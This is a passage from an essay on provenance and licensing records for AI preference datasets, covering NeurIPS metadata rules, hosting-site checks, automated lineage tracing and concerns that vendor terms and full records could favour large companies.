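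The conference has since made a minimum set of those fields mandatory. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced an online editor and a validator to help authors, and warned that reviewers would see a flag on incomplete submissions. Adding vendor terms and a withdrawal contact to the required set would be a small further step.

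The validator checks that the file is complete and well formed and that the data loads, but it can't verify that the entries are true. People can also answer a question without giving the information it was meant to collect. Authors completing the NeurIPS checklist are supposed to state the version and license of each dataset they use, but the whole justification in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) is "Ultrafeedback is properly cited," which gives neither.

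#### Hosting sites and funders

A hosting site could ask for separate licenses for prompts, responses and judgments when someone uploads preference data. It could also copy the record when a user duplicates a dataset, and warn the user if the new license label is more permissive than the old one. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend automated checks and documentation templates for similar reasons.

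Hugging Face already runs a "Librarian Bot" that proposes missing metadata, such as a dataset's language, to repository owners. One model's edit history includes two of the bot's changes, one adding the base model and the other updating a dataset's ID. A bot could propose links to upstream datasets in the same way, but it can't supply a generation date or a basis for consent.

Publishers might also document their data voluntarily if doing so attracted users. Liang and colleagues added pages describing models, in two batches. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in one batch, with no significant change in a comparison group. Downloads for the 26 models in the other batch showed no clear effect, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The pages were general descriptions of models, so these results are weak evidence that a provenance record would make a preference dataset more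 popular.

Funders could include the unpaid hours in a grant and hold back the last payment until the record is public. This would help most with university datasets and hardly at all with hobbyists' uploads.

#### Automated tracing

For older datasets, software could draft the record from existing documents. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on extracting 30 Croissant fields from papers about datasets. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading each paper in one pass, scored 0.71 out of 1. Newer models may do better, but they can't extract undocumented facts. In the 102 papers with human-checked answers, 27.7% of the fields had no documented value, although some of the missing facts may appear on the datasets' pages.

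Dates are a particular problem. Fewer than a quarter of the 602 papers in the full benchmark said when the creators collected the data.

Tracing upstream datasets is more promising, and cost is no longer a major obstacle. Arda and colleagues report that users created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025. Checking all of them would cost about $9,300 a month at the $0.29 per dataset reported for NEXUS. Li and colleagues say their lineage system can trace new datasets as they appear. A hosting site could run such a tool at upload and ask the publisher to confirm or correct the links, which would take much less effort than writing them from scratch.

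### Would full records favor large companies and vendors?

If hosting sites rejected every dataset with a blank field, volunteers might stop publishing. Large companies such as NVIDIA and Amazon might carry on, since they keep logs, employ lawyers and can pay for new annotations. Even among the authors who answered NeurIPS's 2025 survey, 16% had difficulty with hosting, often because their files were very large or the metadata failed to generate.

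This is a good argument for accepting "unknown" as an entry, particularly for older data, but a weaker one against having the fields. Missing records already favor large companies, which can pay for a legal review of unclear data or commission their own data, while a small developer can rely only on the label. Small organizations can also keep good records. The small project that released 500 dialogues made with Claude recorded which of Anthropic's terms applied, whereas most of the large organizations that Jewitt and colleagues checked included no license text.

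Full records might also make vendors' weak claims seem stronger. Jewitt and colleagues cite the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile. If every pair lists a vendor's terms, downloaders may treat someone else's doubtful promise to the vendor as a rule that applies to them.

Publishers could easily fill a field for vendor terms with statements that tell users to follow OpenAI's rules but don't explain how. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that Hugging Face pages that mention the EU's AI Act mostly cover who is responsible for complying rather than how anyone complies.

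The wording of the entry can prevent much of this. "The publisher accepted these terms on June 9" refers only to the publisher, and it helps a downloader show that someone else made the promise. The entry does create a small legal risk for downloaders. If a vendor sued one for inducing a breach, the entry would help prove that the downloader knew about the contract, though not that the downloader caused the breach. Users need the entry to reliably avoid a vendor's text, and anyone who considers the terms unenforceable can ignore it.
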